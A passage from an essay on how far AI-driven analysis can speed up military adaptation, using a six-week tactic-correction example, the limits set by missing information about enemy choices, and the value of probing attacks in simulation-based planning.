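Even when information is only slow to arrive, faster analysis has a limited effect on the whole cycle. Suppose an army needs six weeks to correct a tactic: two weeks of fighting to notice the problem, one to work out a solution, and three to build equipment and train the troops. An AI system that found the solution instantly would reduce the cycle to five weeks. To match Amodei's tenfold speed-up, the army would have to cut the cycle to about four days. It would need to notice problems after far fewer battles and change equipment mostly by updating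 its software, which is conceivable for a drone's guidance program but not for an armoured division that needs new vehicles.

The enemy's future choices are the clearest example of information that may be missing altogether, and the tiny differences that tip a chaotic battle may be another. However, intelligence can change how much is known beforehand. A better sensor may find a reserve that Red thought it had hidden, and a well-placed spy may report a decision on the day Red makes it, though Red can respond by deciding later.

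A military concept can allow for what planners cannot know in advance. For example, an army can open with a small attack, see how the enemy responds and only then commit its main force. The opening attack takes time and gives up surprise, and it has no benefit in a simulator where the army already knows how the enemy will respond. A search program will find it useful only if the simulator gives the enemy several plausible responses and hides which one it will use until the army has moved.
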